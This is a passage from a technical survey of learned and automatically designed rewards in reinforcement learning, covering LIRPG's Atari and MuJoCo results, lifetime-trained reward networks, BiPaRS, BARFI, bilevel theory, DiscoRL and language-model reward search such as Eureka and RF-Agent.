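Ordinary policy gradient would also have made the first action more likely after this episode, but LIRPG has an advantage in the next one. Suppose β = 1, so the intrinsic rewards for A become 0.235 and 0.47. The agent picks A and then B, and earns no extrinsic reward. An ordinary policy-gradient learner has no reward to learn from and does not change. The LIRPG agent receives 0.235 for its first action, because its reward network learned from the earlier episode. The agent's policy weight for that step therefore rises by 0.235 × 0.38 ≈ 0.09.

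One lucky episode cannot show whether the first action mattered. If it didn't, and B also had an adjustable intrinsic reward, episodes that began with B would earn the extrinsic reward just as often. The intrinsic rewards for the two first actions would then rise together on average, and neither would gain an advantage.

### Fifteen Atari games

Zheng and colleagues first added LIRPG to an A2C agent on 15 Atari games. Its reward network received the same screen images as the policy and gave each action a reward between −1 and 1. Another network predicted future extrinsic rewards, because each update used only five steps from each of 16 parallel games. Each agent trained for 50 million steps, and the researchers did five separate runs.

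Agents with LIRPG scored higher than plain A2C on all 15 games, and by more than 10% on nine of them, on a scale that measures improvement relative to human scores. The weight on the intrinsic reward, λ, was small, ranging from 0.003 to 0.05, so an intrinsic reward was never more than a twentieth of the largest extrinsic reward, although the agent received one at every step.

The researchers also tested whether a much simpler bonus could match the learned reward. Because an agent that stays alive longer scores more in many Atari games, they trained A2C with a live bonus, a constant reward for every step. They tried four bonus sizes on two games and used the best, 0.01, on all 15. LIRPG did better than A2C with the live bonus on every game except *Space Invaders* and *Asterix*.

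To see what the reward network had learned, the researchers took one good run of each game, froze its networks and let the agent play for another 100,000 steps. For most actions, the intrinsic reward varied between situations, so the network had learned more than a fixed preference for certain actions. The agent also tended to choose actions with a high average intrinsic reward. That is weaker evidence that the reward guided the policy, since LIRPG raises the intrinsic reward of actions that already lead to extrinsic reward.

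### Robots with late rewards

The other experiments used PPO and five simulated bodies from the MuJoCo benchmark: Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. Zheng and colleagues made the tasks harder by accumulating the extrinsic reward and giving it to the agent only every 10, 20 or 40 steps. They trained each agent for a million steps and repeated each experiment ten times.

With a delay of 20 steps, LIRPG clearly improved on plain PPO for four of the five bodies but did worse on Ant. The live bonus, which the agents received without delay, helped on Hopper and Walker2d. LIRPG did about as well as the live bonus on HalfCheetah and better on the other four.

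The researchers also trained policies on the intrinsic reward alone, using the extrinsic reward only to train the reward network. On three robots, these agents did about as well as those trained on both rewards. They did worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. A live bonus alone could not have taught the robots to move forward, because a robot gets the same bonus for standing still. The reward network must therefore have captured a good part of the task.

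The delay may also make that task easier than it sounds. The original benchmark rewards each step for what the robot has just done, and the delayed version only adds up 20 of these rewards before delivering the total. A network that takes the robot's current state and action as input could learn to approximate the original reward, so some of LIRPG's gain may come from undoing a delay that the researchers introduced.

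### Twenty-four settings against one

The Atari comparison favours LIRPG because only LIRPG was tuned for each game. Zheng and colleagues tried six values of λ and four values of the weight on the prediction error of the reward network's companion network. They reported the best of these 24 combinations for each game, while plain A2C kept its default settings.

As with AutoRL's best trial, the score of the best of 24 combinations is partly luck. Suppose the 24 combinations and the baseline differed only by luck, and each had the same number of runs. LIRPG's best combination would still beat the baseline on any given game with a probability of 24/25, or 96%, and on all 15 games with a probability of 0.96¹⁵, or about 54%. Beating the baseline on all 15 games is therefore very weak evidence that the intrinsic reward helps. The nine gains of over 10% are more persuasive, although picking the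 best combination inflates those too.

The robot experiments answer this objection well. LIRPG used the same settings for all five bodies, with λ fixed at 1, while the live-bonus agents used the best of four bonus sizes for each body. LIRPG still did better than plain PPO on four of the five. A fair test on Atari would have given A2C 24 combinations of its own settings, such as the learning rate. Dierkes and colleagues later found that tuning the learning settings often helped more than tuning the reward, which suggests that this extra tuning could have closed part of the gap.

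Zheng and colleagues chose 15 Atari games on which A2C was known to do well but learned slowly enough to leave room for improvement. This is a sensible way to look for an effect when computing time is short, but it makes the average gain on these games weak evidence about Atari games in general.

### Looking one update ahead

LIRPG adjusts an intrinsic reward according to its effect on the next policy update. In the boxes experiment of Singh and colleagues, the best reward led agents to open boxes during 10,000 steps without food, so that they were ready when food arrived. LIRPG could not have found that reward in a single lifetime, because every extrinsic return is zero while there is no food, so ∇θ′ J is zero and the reward network is not updated. LIRPG is useful for helping an agent make better use of extrinsic rewards it already receives.

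*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) also concludes that LIRPG may be ineffective when extrinsic rewards are extremely sparse. The robot experiments don't contradict this, because with a delay of 20 steps an agent still receives 50 rewards in a 1,000-step episode.

One remedy is to add a separate reward for exploration. Jayakody, Rosati and Rajendran tested this in a paper in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), using agents that played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and have to give each other hints. The exploration bonus, RND, was large in unfamiliar situations and shrank as they became familiar. The researchers tuned the reward weights with three runs per setting, then made ten new runs of each method.

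LIRPG alone did about as well as plain PPO. LIRPG and RND together had the highest average score. This was a statistically significant improvement over PPO (p = 0.013) but not over RND alone (p = 0.061), so it is uncertain whether the learned reward added anything to the exploration bonus.

In the best combination, the learned reward had a weight of only 0.01, which the researchers took as a sign that a stronger learned reward can do harm. The weight λ was also very small in the original Atari experiments. However, 0.01 was the smallest weight in the search grid for LIRPG, so the search did not test smaller weights or zero.

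Another remedy is to account for the reward's effect beyond a single policy update. Zhang, Stadie and Ba (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem*, write out the full derivative of the extrinsic return with respect to the reward's parameters. It includes terms for how earlier rewards shaped the current policy, whereas LIRPG keeps only the term for the latest update. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) goes furthest and accounts for the reward's effect over an agent's whole lifetime.

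Longer chains of updates are possible in practice. In *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, Cho and Tran (2026) apply the chain rule through five policy updates, but they keep the intrinsic rewards fixed and use the gradient to improve the policy from which those updates start.

### Scoring an update on its own data

Reusing the episode reduces the experience needed, but LIRPG then checks each update against the data that produced it. If an action was followed by a high return by luck, the policy step makes the action more likely, and LIRPG then updates the reward network as if the same return confirmed that this change was right. A new episode would often reveal the mistake.

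*Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same one-step derivative to tune a coefficient in the policy's learning rule, but evaluates each update on a separate batch of data. Its agents learn from a fixed set of recorded experience, so a second batch requires no extra interaction with the environment. An agent that has to play every episode itself would need to play more episodes to collect a second batch, so it has more reason to reuse the first.

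In the published NIPS 2018 reviews of the LIRPG paper, one reviewer asked whether importance sampling could make the gradients too large. This is a smaller worry. Importance sampling multiplies each term by the new probability of an action divided by the old one. In the worked example, this ratio is about 1.24 (0.62/0.5) after a very large policy step with α = 1. The Atari agents started with α = 0.0007, which usually keeps the ratio much closer to 1, and the program also capped the size of the gradients.

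Another reviewer found the derivation of the reward update "hardly convincing" and said it lacked theoretical support. The chain rule is sound for a single update, but LIRPG has no result like the one for PGRD, which shows where repeated updates lead, and no guarantee about the optimal policy.

### A reward that changes during training

The policy in LIRPG learns from a reward that keeps changing. This makes returns harder to predict, because experience from a few updates ago reflects an older reward function. Cho and Tran warn that an agent may fail to recognise that it has completed a task if changing or badly scaled intrinsic rewards obscure the extrinsic one.

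Zheng and colleagues limited this risk by keeping λ small on Atari and by reducing the reward network's step size to zero during training. But the reward network and the policy started with the same step size, so at first the reward was not changing slowly relative to the policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) still lists how the speed of such changes relates to the learner's stability as an open question.

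As with population-based training, the reward function learned by the end of training may not suit an untrained agent. Zheng and colleagues did not train new agents on the final reward functions, so their results support the procedure as a whole and not any particular reward function it produced.

### Tests with ordinary rewards

Zhang and colleagues ran the original LIRPG code on the standard MuJoCo tasks, where the agent receives its reward at every step. Over five runs per task, LIRPG did not improve on PPO's final performance and was sometimes unstable. They were promoting their own method, which did better, so they had little reason to tune LIRPG carefully. Even so, this is the most direct check on the earlier robot results, which showed a gain when rewards were delayed.

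This fits the theory of optimal rewards, because PPO has less of a shortfall to make up when every step brings a reward. Zhang and colleagues suggest that LIRPG may work best with sparse rewards. But they object to the delayed tasks as a test of sparsity, because a delayed reward arrives at regular intervals whatever the agent does, while a truly sparse one usually arrives only after real progress. Since extremely sparse rewards are also a problem for LIRPG, it can help only in a fairly narrow range of tasks, where the extrinsic reward arrives often enough to train the reward network but not so promptly that the policy can do without an intrinsic reward.

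Nobody has explained the failure on Ant, which one of the NIPS reviewers also raised. Zheng and colleagues suggest only that tuning the settings for each body might help. Later summaries tend to omit the failure. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) says LIRPG consistently outperforms agents trained only on extrinsic rewards, which is wrong for Ant, though it adds that the method needs careful tuning.

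## Learning a reward across many lifetimes, and later gradient methods

LIRPG adjusts a reward while one agent learns one task, and it judges each adjustment by the effect of the next policy update. But some behaviour takes longer to improve results. For example, an agent that spends an episode testing an unfamiliar object may score badly in that episode but better in the next fifty.

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zheng, Oh, Singh and five DeepMind researchers returned to the optimal reward problem of 2009. They trained a single reward network over many lifetimes, each with a new agent and often a new task.

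### One reward for many agents

Training works as follows:

1. Draw a task at random and create an agent with random policy weights.
2. Let the agent learn by policy gradient for a whole lifetime, from 50 to 5,000 episodes depending on the experiment. It learns from the intrinsic reward alone.
3. During that lifetime, keep adjusting the reward network to increase the lifetime return, which is the discounted extrinsic reward from all the episodes together.
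4. Discard the agent, keep the reward network and start again.

The researchers ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the reward network 200,000 times. Because every agent starts from scratch, only the reward network can carry knowledge from one lifetime to the next.

LIRPG's reward network receives only the current state and action, so it gives the same bonus for the first visit to a room as for the hundredth. The 2020 network is recurrent, which gives it an internal memory. At each step it takes in the latest state, action and extrinsic reward, and whether the episode has ended. The memory carries over from one episode to the next, so the network can reward the first visit to a room and stop rewarding later ones. The agent's policy has no such memory, so earlier episodes can influence it only through the rewards that change its weights.

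When a new agent learns from the finished network, the network's weights stay fixed and only its memory changes, whereas LIRPG's weights change throughout training. For adaptive rewards in general, Bahrpeyma draws the same distinction between revising a reward's parameters and letting the reward vary with the situation.

### Cutting the derivative short

The meta-gradient comes from the same chain rule as in LIRPG, but both parts now cover more time:

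∇η J = E[ Gₜ ∇θ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θₜ) · ∇η θₜ ]

Here Gₜ is the extrinsic return from step t to the end of the agent's life, including later episodes. The factor ∇η θₜ measures how all the intrinsic rewards so far have shaped the current policy. Calculating it exactly would require differentiating through thousands of policy updates, which takes too much computation. The program therefore runs five updates, differentiates back through them and adjusts the reward network. It then treats the resulting policy as a constant and repeats the process.

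Five updates cover only a small part of a lifetime, so they say little about rewards that arrive much later. A second recurrent network, the lifetime value function V, predicts those from the agent's history:

Gₜ ≈ rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(history up to step t + n)

Suppose an agent tests an object and finds it is worth 0.8. The history now includes this discovery, and V rises because agents with such histories usually go back to the object. The reward network therefore gets credit for encouraging the test before those later visits happen.

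The term "lifetime return" slightly overstates how far ahead the objective looks, though. The researchers discounted rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward 1,000 steps away keeps only about 0.004% of its value. The objective therefore covers many episodes if each lasts ten steps or fewer, but only a few if they last 100. In the boxes experiment of Singh and colleagues, where food arrived after 10,000 steps, a network trained with this discount factor could learn to prepare an agent for food only shortly before it arrived.

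### Four grid worlds

The researchers tested the method in four small grid worlds and averaged the results over 30 runs. They compared agents that learned from the finished reward network with agents that learned from the extrinsic reward, some of which also received a bonus for rarely visited states.

In Empty Rooms, the invisible goal is one square in a house of four rooms, and it stays in the same place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged agents to visit new places until they found the goal, and then to go straight back to it in every later episode. The hand-designed exploration bonuses also helped agents search, but they kept encouraging exploration after agents had found the goal. The learned reward had an advantage here because every lifetime it was trained on had exactly one goal.

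Random ABC is a single room with three objects, A, B and C, and reaching any of them ends the episode. At the start of each lifetime, the program draws a value between −1 and 1 for A, between −0.5 and 0 for B, and between 0 and 0.5 for C. These values stay fixed for 50 episodes.

An agent that always goes to C earns 0.25 per episode on average. Testing A earns 0 on average, which is worse within that episode. But an agent that knows both values and returns to the better object earns about 0.40 per episode, which makes up for the reward lost in the test within two episodes. The learned reward led agents to test both objects and then return to the better one. In a lifetime where A was worth 0.2 and C 0.1, it favoured A in the first episode, C in the second and A from then on, and it discouraged B throughout. The agents did nearly as well as a hand-written strategy that tests A and C once each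 and then sticks with the better one.

Key-Box adds a key, which the agent must pick up before it can open a box containing A, B or C. The key is worth nothing, and the positions of all the objects change in every episode, which gives more than 3 billion possible states. Agents that learned from the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box. Agents that used the learned reward opened boxes almost optimally, because the reward network had learned that every box needs a key.

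In Non-stationary ABC, A is worth 1 and C is worth −1, and the two values swap every 250 episodes. A few episodes before a swap, the learned reward for going to the better object became negative. This made the agent's choices more random, so it recovered faster after the swap than agents with other rewards. A policy gradient agent that goes to A in 99% of episodes tries C at most about once in 100 episodes, so it may take a long time to notice that C has become valuable. A more random policy tries C sooner but gives up some reward before the swap, a loss that only an objective spanning several episodes can justify.

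The swaps came at the same times in every lifetime, so the network could have learned to prepare for them just by keeping track of time. The experiment doesn't show that a learned reward can prepare an agent for changes at irregular times.

All these comparisons are biased towards the learned reward, because the reward network had trained on many earlier lifetimes while the other agents started with no knowledge. They show that a reward can store knowledge, but not that it is the best place to store it. A fairer comparison is with RL², which trains a recurrent policy on the same distribution of tasks and passes that policy on directly. RL² did better than the learned reward because its policy had already learned how to move around and what to look for. Unlike that policy, the learned reward can also train agents with different actions or learning algorithms.

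The researchers also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Without the agent's history, the reward network did much worse, as expected in worlds where the right reward depends on what the agent has already found. Replacing the lifetime return with the return of a single episode hurt performance in every world except Empty Rooms, where finding the goal increases the return of that same episode. In the other three worlds, an agent sometimes has to accept a bad episode to learn something useful.

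### Learning how far to trust an engineer's reward

Both LIRPG and the lifetime method learn a reward from scratch, but engineers often have a rough idea of what would help. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, start from a shaping reward f that an engineer has written and learn a weight z for it:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + z(s, a) · f(s, a)

The weight comes from a neural network and can vary by state and action. A weight of 1 adds the shaping reward as written, a weight of 0 removes it, and a negative weight reverses its sign. The outer loop trains this network to increase the extrinsic return.

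Their method, BiPaRS, has three versions, which estimate the effect of the weights on the policy differently:

- Explicit mapping feeds the weight to the policy as an extra input, so the program can differentiate the policy with respect to it directly.
- Meta-gradient learning differentiates through the latest policy update, as LIRPG does.
- Incremental meta-gradient learning also carries the derivative forward from one update to the next, so earlier weights count too.

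Hu and colleagues tested BiPaRS on a task where a cart must keep a hinged pole upright for 200 steps. The only extrinsic reward is −1 when the pole falls. With a helpful shaping reward, which adds 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole leans, all the agents that used it did well. In the version with a fixed set of actions, they kept the pole up for almost 200 steps, compared with 170 for plain PPO.

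The researchers then reversed the shaping reward, so that it penalised the right pushes. Agents that simply added it to the extrinsic reward failed. BiPaRS learned negative weights for it, and in the continuous-action task, its two meta-gradient variants still kept the pole up for about 180 steps. New policies trained with these learned weights improved faster and ended up better than plain PPO. This shows that a reward learned during one agent's training can also help train a new agent, at least on the same task. LIRPG was never tested this way.

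These tests were easy in one respect, because the shaping reward was either helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere, and the program only had to find the correct sign for its weight. When Hu and colleagues replaced the weight network with a single adjustable number, the program learned faster than with any of the three versions of BiPaRS. The network was better only when they made the shaping reward helpful for a pole leaning right and harmful for one leaning left.

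On simulated robots, the shaping reward encouraged low torque, which can conflict with moving fast. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the two meta-gradient versions first reduced the torque and later raised it. They scored far higher than the other methods.

BiPaRS needs a shaping reward that it can turn into something useful, but that reward doesn't have to be useful at first, since BiPaRS also coped with a harmful one and, less well, with random numbers. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2021) therefore overstates the problem when it objects that BiPaRS needs a useful shaping reward to begin with. Its own method, ROSA, trains a second agent that builds the shaping reward from scratch and adds it only in states where it matters.

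### Differentiating the end of training

The methods so far follow the effect of a reward through one or a few policy updates. BARFI, by Gupta and colleagues, instead uses implicit differentiation to calculate how a small change to the reward would change the policy that learning ends with. This doesn't require a record of the updates that led to that policy.

Suppose the policy has one weight θ, the reward has one weight φ, and the learner's average update is φ − 2θ. Learning stops when the update is zero, at θ = φ/2. If φ then rises by 0.01, the update at the old θ becomes 0.01. Each increase of 0.01 in θ lowers the update by 0.02, so θ has to rise by 0.005 before learning stops again. The derivative of the final θ with respect to φ is therefore 0.005/0.01 = 0.5.

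With a neural network, the number 2 in this example becomes a matrix with a row and a column for every policy weight, and the program has to invert it. BARFI approximates the inverse with a series, so its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. Gupta and colleagues also tried a version that stores every update, which learned successfully too but needed more memory and computation as the number of updates grew.

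BARFI blends the extrinsic reward, the engineer's reward and a learned extra term, with weights that vary from state to state. It also learns the discount factor and penalises high values. With a low discount factor, the agent gives most weight to immediate rewards, so it can do well only if those rewards already guide it towards the goal. The penalty therefore favours rewards that give quick and useful feedback.

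The researchers tested BARFI on the pole task, which had a maximum score of 500, and on the mountain car task. The engineer's reward function rewarded choosing the same actions as a good policy or a bad one. In the partly helpful case, it rewarded speed.

| Method | Pole, helpful reward | Pole, harmful reward | Car, helpful reward | Car, partly helpful reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards simply added | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
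| Potential-based shaping | 9.0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

BARFI had a slight disadvantage when the engineer's reward was good, but it avoided severe failures when the reward was bad. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the other methods stopped making progress when the researchers quadrupled the penalty on torque, while BARFI still learned.

The strange results for potential-based shaping arose because the potential depended on the action, whereas the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell covers potentials that depend on the state. An agent that chooses the right action at every step gets γ − 1 times the bonus, which is slightly negative, so good advice became a small penalty and bad advice could help. These results are therefore weak evidence about potential-based shaping in its usual form.

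BARFI assumes that learning reaches a stable end point, which is reasonable for an agent with plenty of training time. But in Sorg's fishing experiment, the best reward for a short life penalised the most valuable food because the agent had too little time to benefit from it. BARFI can't account for such a time limit because it takes its derivative at the end of training.

### A reward for each member of a team

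When several agents share a reward, each has difficulty telling whether its own actions helped. If a team wins a battle, a soldier that ran away gets the same reward as those that fought. In *LIIR* (2019), Du and colleagues gave every agent its own learned intrinsic reward. Each agent also had its own proxy critic, a network that predicted returns including the intrinsic reward and guided the agent's policy updates. The outer loop trained all the intrinsic rewards to increase the team's reward, so if training succeeded, no agent's intrinsic reward would encourage it to harm the team.

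Du and colleagues tested the method on battles in the video game *StarCraft II*. According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *LIIR*, it outperformed the leading methods on these tasks, though reviewers raised concerns about the paper's clarity. A person still has to choose how much the intrinsic reward counts. In a follow-up, *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers again tune this weight, λ, by hand.

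### How much experience the outer loop needs

Theorists call this two-loop structure bilevel reinforcement learning, and their recent work asks how much experience such a search needs.

Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, proved that the number of samples needs to grow only as 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the average squared size of the remaining outer gradient. When ε is small, small changes to the reward would hardly improve the outer objective. The best earlier bound was 1/ε³. For ε = 0.01, the new bound gives 10,000 and the earlier one gives a million, each multiplied by constants that the theory doesn't specify.

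The improvement comes from an inner learner that, like SAC, receives a bonus for randomness. If its policy can take any form, the best policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where τ is the strength of the bonus. The program can differentiate this formula instead of inverting a matrix as BARFI does. It only needs the derivative of each Q-value with respect to the reward's parameters. Since a Q-value is a sum of future rewards, its derivative is a sum of future reward derivatives. The program can learn that sum with an algorithm like Q-learning, using the derivative of the reward in place of the reward.

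The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The inner problem satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the gradient can be close to zero only if the policy is close to the best one. The learner therefore never gets stuck on a mediocre policy.
- For each reward the search visits, at least one best policy is separate from any others nearby and shifts smoothly when the reward changes.
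- Rewards and the logarithms of action probabilities stay within fixed limits, so no action's probability comes arbitrarily close to zero.
- The policy network can come close to the ideal formula. Any mismatch leaves an error that more data can't remove.

The earlier 1/ε³ result also needed a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition involving the outer objective, which Saxena and colleagues do not require. But they still need the condition on the inner problem, which is unrealistic for many robot tasks. In AutoRL's Humanoid Standup experiments, most agents levelled off at heights where they were probably sitting or kneeling, and the condition rules out such plateaus.

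The same assumption removes most of the reason for searching for a reward, since a substitute reward can help only an imperfect learner. The result is more relevant to learning a reward from people's preferences between pairs of behaviours, the application that Saxena and colleagues work out in detail, because in that case the designer has no extrinsic reward to use instead. Even so, the theorem guarantees only a reward that small changes no longer improve, which may not be the best one overall.

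### From learning the reward to learning the whole update rule

The methods above learn the reward and leave the learning algorithm as people designed it. Researchers can also learn the algorithm itself.

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for learning both what an agent should predict and how it should use the predictions to improve. The resulting rule, Learned Policy Gradient, was trained only in toy environments but also made real progress on Atari games. Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* instead uses evolution to search over loss functions, the formulas a learner tries to minimise. With a population of about 300, good loss functions appeared after 20,000 to 50,000 mutations, or about three days of training.

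Progress was slower for rules with little built-in structure. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) says that attempts to discover such rules had not yet succeeded. The paper describes learning one component within a family of algorithms that includes PPO, studying the result, and using the findings to write a new algorithm as an ordinary formula.

The most successful learned rule so far is DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published in *Nature*. Oh and Singh had worked on LIRPG, and several of their coauthors on the lifetime rewards of 2020. A DiscoRL agent produces a policy and a set of extra predictions with no predefined meaning. A neural network called the meta-network takes in these predictions and the rewards from the environment, and determines how the policy and the predictions should change. Hundreds of agents share the same meta-network and learn in parallel in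 different environments. The outer loop estimates how well they perform and adjusts the meta-network by meta-gradient.

The researchers trained a first version, Disco57, on the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. They then used it unchanged to train agents on two other collections of games, ProcGen and DMLab-30. For a second version, Disco103, they added these two collections to the training environments. They also tested both versions on *Crafter*, *NetHack* and *Sokoban*, which were not used to train either version. Across the benchmarks, DiscoRL outperformed the best existing algorithms or was competitive with them. The tests on new games are stronger evidence than the Atari result, because the rule was trained on the Atari games. Performance also improved as the researchers added more varied environments to the training set.

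The extra predictions carried useful information about the near future, such as when a large reward was coming or how random the policy would become. An engineer might otherwise have tried to provide some of this guidance through an intrinsic reward.

The intrinsic reward in LIRPG affects the agent only by changing its policy updates, and a flexible enough learned update rule could in principle make the same changes directly. A better learner also has less to gain from a substitute reward. DiscoRL therefore weakens the case for learning a reward just to make training more efficient on tasks that already have a good one.

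DiscoRL does not make learned rewards redundant. It still needs a reward from the environment, both to train each agent and to evaluate its update rule, so someone has to provide one for every new task. Its designers also trained it to work across very different games, while the reward network in Key-Box stored a fact about one family of tasks, that boxes need keys. An engineer could train a DiscoRL agent on a learned reward, but it is unknown whether the reward would still help such a strong learner. Comparisons in this area are scarce, and *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a severe lack of them even among methods that learn update rules.

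## Language models as the source of new reward code

A language model can draw on the code and text it was trained on to write reward programs, whereas a system like PushGP mutates them at random. For a task in which two robot hands lift a pot, the model can write a reward term for the distance between the hands and the handles, then propose a different term if the trained agents never lift the pot. The outer loop otherwise stays the same. It trains an agent with each candidate reward and uses the true objective to select which candidates to keep.

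The advantage is greatest for complicated programs. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) evolve complete learning rules. They argue that random edits would rarely produce a working rule because its parts depend on each other.

### Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, introduced the loop that most later methods modify:

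1. Give the language model, GPT-4, a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's source code that define the state and the actions, without any reward code.
2. Ask for a reward function in Python that returns the total reward and the value of each term. Sample 16 answers independently.
3. Train an agent on each reward function that runs, and score the agent on the true objective.
4. Take the best reward function of the round and summarise in text how the task score and each term changed during training.
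5. Ask for 16 revised versions and return to step 3.

After five rounds, the search returns the best reward function from any round. Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches per task, for a total of 400 candidates.

Sampling 16 reward functions at once protects the search against faulty code. If half of all reward functions crashed, the chance of all 16 crashing would be about 1 in 65,000. In every environment, at least one of the first 16 ran.

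The summary in step 4, which the researchers call reward reflection, gives the model more information than a score does. A success rate of zero doesn't show which reward term is at fault. If the summary shows that one term stayed constant throughout training, the model can rescale or replace it.

### A revision, term by term

Ma and colleagues give an example for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. In the table, d is how far the object is from that orientation, m is the distance in metres from the object to the nearest fingertip, and ω is how fast the object spins.

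| Term | First version | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | exp(−20d) | exp(−30d) |
| Distance | m | exp(−10m) |
| Spinning | None | exp(−5(ω − 0.5)) if ω is above 0.5, otherwise 0 |
| Total | Rotation + distance | 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × distance − 0.2 × spinning |

A new constant makes the rotation term stricter, lowering its value at d = 0.05 from 0.37 to 0.22. AutoRL could also have made this change, but not the other two.

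The new formula for the distance term corrects a mistake. The first version rewarded the hand more the farther it was from the object, with 0.05 points at 5 centimetres and 0.10 at 10. Two of the graduate students in the study by Lee and colleagues made the same error with their robot arm. The revised term gives 0.61 points at 5 centimetres and 0.37 at 10, before weighting.

The spinning term is new and contains a mistake. Its name in the code suggests a penalty for spinning too fast, but the formula gives 0.61 at ω = 0.6 and only 0.007 at ω = 1.5. The penalty is largest just above the threshold and almost disappears when the object spins quickly. A search that selects rewards by the trained agent's score can keep such a term if it does little damage, but an engineer can quickly find the mistake by reading the code.

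### Eureka against human-written rewards

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten different robots. Nine tasks came from the Isaac Gym benchmark and 20 from Bi-DexHands, in which two robot hands must cooperate, for example to pass an object. The main baseline was the reward function that the benchmarks' creators had written for each task.

The paper's headline result is that Eureka outperformed the human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In the detailed results, Eureka's rewards were equal to or better than the human ones on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks. This is 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%, so the headline figure seems to count draws as wins.

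To compare Eureka's rewards with the human ones, the researchers trained five new agents on each final reward, so a single lucky run could not decide the result. They also kept PPO settings that the benchmarks' creators had tuned for the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka could choose from hundreds of candidates per task, while the researchers did no further search on the human rewards.

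The other baseline, L2R, has a language model set the parameters of ready-made reward terms, which the researchers built from the human rewards where possible. L2R kept up on simple tasks such as balancing a pole but fell far behind on the robot hand tasks. This suggests that free-form code helps on difficult tasks, although L2R had a smaller search budget, with 16 candidates and no revisions, compared with 80 candidates over five rounds for Eureka.

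*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) tested whether revising reward code works better than generating many first attempts. It used a related method that writes both the reward and the agent's observations, and compared a search over 30 successive candidates with 30 independent answers to the same initial prompt. On all four tasks compared, the best independent answer did far worse than the best result of the search. On a task with a four-legged robot, for example, the independent answers had an average success rate of 21.5%, while the search reached 55%. The model's prior knowledge therefore gave the search a starting point, but most of the success came from using training results.

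### Tree search

Eureka includes only the best reward from the previous round in each new prompt, even if an earlier round produced a better one. Several methods from 2026 keep more of the search history and differ in how they use it.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, store all the rewards in a tree, in which each reward is a child of the one it revises. To decide which reward to revise next, the program starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

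(Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min) + λ [ √(2 log(N_parent + 1) / N) + σ(v) ]

Q reflects the scores of a reward and its descendants, and the first fraction rescales it to between 0 and 1. N is the number of times the search has visited this reward, and N_parent is the same count for its parent. The square root is large for rewards the search has rarely visited. The weight λ shrinks during the search, so the program explores early and concentrates on good rewards later.

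Suppose the parent has had nine visits. One child has a rescaled Q of 0.8 and six visits, and another has a rescaled Q of 0.5 and one visit. Without the last term, their values at λ = 0.4 are 1.15 and 1.36, so the program revises the second child, which has fewer visits. At λ = 0.1 the values are 0.89 and 0.71, so it revises the first, which has the higher Q.

The last term, σ(v), helps distinguish among the many early rewards whose agents score zero and which therefore have the same Q. The language model estimates how likely each reward is to produce an expert policy, and σ scales these estimates relative to each other. These estimates are only guesses by the model that wrote the rewards, and they have less influence as λ shrinks.

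The program then asks for five kinds of revision:

- Add, remove or restructure a term.
- Change the weights and other constants.
- Combine the reward with parts of other high-scoring rewards.
- Review the sequence of revisions that led to this reward, and continue from what worked.
- Write something structurally different from rewards elsewhere in the tree.

Gao and colleagues tested RF-Agent on 17 tasks from Isaac Gym and Bi-DexHands and report better results than earlier language-model methods. They argue that greedy searches like Eureka converge too early, and that evolutionary searches like REvolve also make poor use of past feedback. REvolve keeps a population of reward functions and was designed to use human judges, though later comparisons run it without them.

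### Separate roles

*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives one language model three sets of instructions. As the Explorer, it writes rewards that depart from the best ones so far. As the Guardian, it makes cautious changes to the current best, such as capping a term or rebalancing the weights. As the Evolver, it combines two good rewards and makes small changes to the result. All three roles draw on a pool of the five best rewards from any round.

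Each search has five rounds of 16 candidates. The first round uses no roles. The Explorer writes 12 candidates in the second round, 8 in the third, 4 in the fourth and none in the fifth. The other two roles share the rest.

The researchers publish the code for a task in which two hands lift a pot by its handles. The first reward had a success rate of zero. Judging by the code, this was probably because it discouraged the agent from moving the pot. It awarded up to 0.5 points per step for keeping the pot still, wherever the pot was. Moving the pot at a combined speed of 0.5 reduced that award by about 0.32 points, while bringing it from 40 to 30 centimetres from the target added only 0.06.

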